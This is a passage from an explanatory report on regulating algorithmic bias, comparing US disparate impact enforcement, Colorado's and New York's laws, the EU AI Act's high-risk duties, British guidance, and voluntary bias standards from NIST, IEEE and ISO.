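Federal agencies once planned to apply this law widely to AI. In their *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), the Justice Department and other agencies said that existing law covers automated systems. They listed three sources of discrimination: flawed data, opaque models, and developers who misunderstand where and how organisations will use their systems. The third is close to what Selbst and colleagues call the framing trap.

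In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, and that September the EEOC moved to close its pending disparate impact complaints. The order did not repeal the law. *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, issued by the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states, argues that a president cannot rewrite statutes by order, and that states and private individuals can still enforce them. But an applicant who sues alone has to find the evidence and a lawyer, and a law that relies on public audits helps only if employers publish them.

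Colorado's 2024 AI act, as passed, required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and required most deployers to assess each system's impact every year. In August 2025, legislators failed to agree on a rewrite and postponed the act's start from February to June 2026. New York's narrower audit requirement took about a year and a half to come into force, including two delays.

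### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk, along with systems for credit scoring and for deciding on public benefits. It divides the work between "providers", who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers:

| Duty | Who has it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights (Article 9) | Provider | Throughout the lifecycle, with regular review |
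| Examine training and test data for bias and try to correct it (Article 10) | Provider | During development |
| Make human oversight possible (Article 14) | Provider | During design |
| Assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system (Article 26) | Deployer | During use |
| Assess the effect on fundamental rights (Article 27) | Some deployers | Before first use, with updates when something changes |
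| Monitor the system after release (Articles 26 and 72) | Both | As long as the system is in use |

These duties cover much more of the decision system than New York's audit does. Article 10 requires data to suit the place and setting where people will use the system, which addresses the portability trap. It also requires providers to look for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, as in predictive policing. Deployers who control the input data must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative.

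New York's law makes the employer, not the vendor, responsible for the audit, but many employers rent their software and cannot see how it works. The Act also reduces this problem by requiring the provider to examine its own data and give deployers instructions that describe the system's limits. If TalentClue's matching counts as high-risk AI, Barcelona Activa should eventually receive some of the information it lacked.

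Only some deployers must carry out the assessment of fundamental rights: public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and those that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. An ordinary company that uses AI to screen job applicants does not have to. The assessment describes who the system will affect, how it might harm them, who will oversee it and how people can complain. Deployers do not have to compare the system with the alternative of not using it. Consulting affected groups is only a suggestion in the Act's preamble, so the Act would not have given Amsterdam's Participation Council a veto.

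The Act sets no fairness measure or threshold. Galdón-Clavell notes that neither EU nor Spanish law has an equivalent of the 0.80 benchmark, although both prohibit indirect discrimination. A provider could comply by comparing false negative rates, selection rates or something else, as long as it can defend the choice. The Act also does not require anyone to calculate how often staff override a system for each group. Deployers must keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, so some will have part of the data needed for that calculation.

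The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The duties for listed uses such as hiring and credit now start on December 2, 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws start on August 2, 2028. Until then there will be no results to compare with the 116 audits from New York.

### British guidance and funding

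Britain has no equivalent of either law. Its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, explains how the existing legal duty to process personal data fairly applies to AI. In March 2023 it added an annex to its AI guidance that covers the AI lifecycle. There it asks organisations to consider whether how they frame a problem, their target variable or their reliance on measurable proxies could cause unfairness, and it describes remedies for different sources of bias. It also warns that passing a statistical test does not guarantee that processing is legally fair. The regulator can penalise unfair processing, but its guidance leaves organisations to choose most of the tests. The regulator also has a framework for auditing AI systems in public bodies and companies, which Ferrara cites as a model.

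The government's Fairness Innovation Challenge, which opened in 2023, funded examples of sociotechnical solutions to bias, meaning ones that went beyond adjusting a model. Four winners, announced in May 2024, worked on higher education, finance, health care and recruitment, with advice from the data protection and equality regulators. The competition's value depends on whether other organisations can reuse the methods, but it imposed no requirements on them, and the grants give them no reason to try.

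### Three voluntary documents

Standards bodies offer organisations more specific instructions. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2022 as SP 1270, is guidance despite its title. It recommends that organisations take a sociotechnical approach and look for three kinds of bias: systemic bias in institutions, statistical bias in data and models, and human bias in how people build and use them. It warns that teams tend to concentrate on statistical bias because it is the easiest to measure.

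IEEE 7003-2024, a standard from the engineering association, is more procedural. An organisation following it keeps a "bias profile", a record of its decisions about bias over the system's life. The organisation also identifies the people the system may affect, checks whether the data represent them, and states the limits within which it has validated the system. A deployer about to use a bail tool for sentencing could see from those limits that the tool had not been validated for that use.

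ISO/IEC TS 12791, an international technical specification from 2024, has the narrowest scope. It covers only models that predict a category (classification) or a number (regression). It describes ways to treat unwanted bias, from setting requirements through data preparation and training to testing and use. It would help the developers of the diabetes tool choose between methods of filling in missing values, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a welfare office should investigate people at all.

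The three documents could support each other, since the first broadens the range of possible sources of bias to consider, the second records what a team did about them and the third offers technical remedies. All three are voluntary unless a contract or a regulator makes them binding. A buyer could ask for a bias profile but, as with an assurance case, a team might complete it only as a formality.

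### Easy to check, or worth checking

New York's experience only partly supports the usual argument for a narrow test, which is that anyone can verify it. The impact ratio takes one division, and the rule defines it so that it cannot exceed 1, yet Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of audits. Auditors had disagreed about which group to use as the reference, and nobody had corrected them. A simple test is easy to verify only if someone is responsible for checking it and knows who was supposed to be tested.

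Broad duties have the opposite weakness, because an inspector can confirm that a risk assessment exists much more easily than judge whether it is any good. Under the AI Act, the provider of a hiring tool will normally assess its own compliance, without an outside body. City & State (2026) reported on a different audit by the New York State Comptroller, this one of New York City's own use of AI. It found that agencies assessed risks voluntarily and that the city relied on them to report which tools they had. If a city cannot be sure what its own agencies use, a regulator will struggle to judge whether thousands of companies took reasonable care.

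The AI Act handles coverage better than New York's law, under which an employer that decides its tool is exempt does not have to tell anyone. Under the AI Act, a provider may decide that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, but it has to document its reasons, and it cannot claim the exemption for a system that profiles people.

Regulators also have to choose how to use thresholds. Meta's settlement set one, which the company met partly by showing housing ads to fewer people. New York's law sets none, so an employer can publish an impact ratio of 0.33 and keep using its hiring tool. A regulator could use a low ratio to trigger a wider inquiry, much as American disparate impact cases do. The quick test would then help the regulator decide which systems need a broad assessment, which takes longer.

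Several of the ten changes that Gerchick and colleagues recommend would make such a system practical. Employers would register an audit with the regulator before using a tool, the regulator would keep every audit in one public place, and auditors would report results for people whose race or sex is unknown. Registration alone would miss employers that use a tool without registering. To find them, the city could require every large employer to state each year whether it uses software to score or rank applicants, and how much weight it gives the results. Failing to report would then be a violation, and an inspector could prove that a statement was false.
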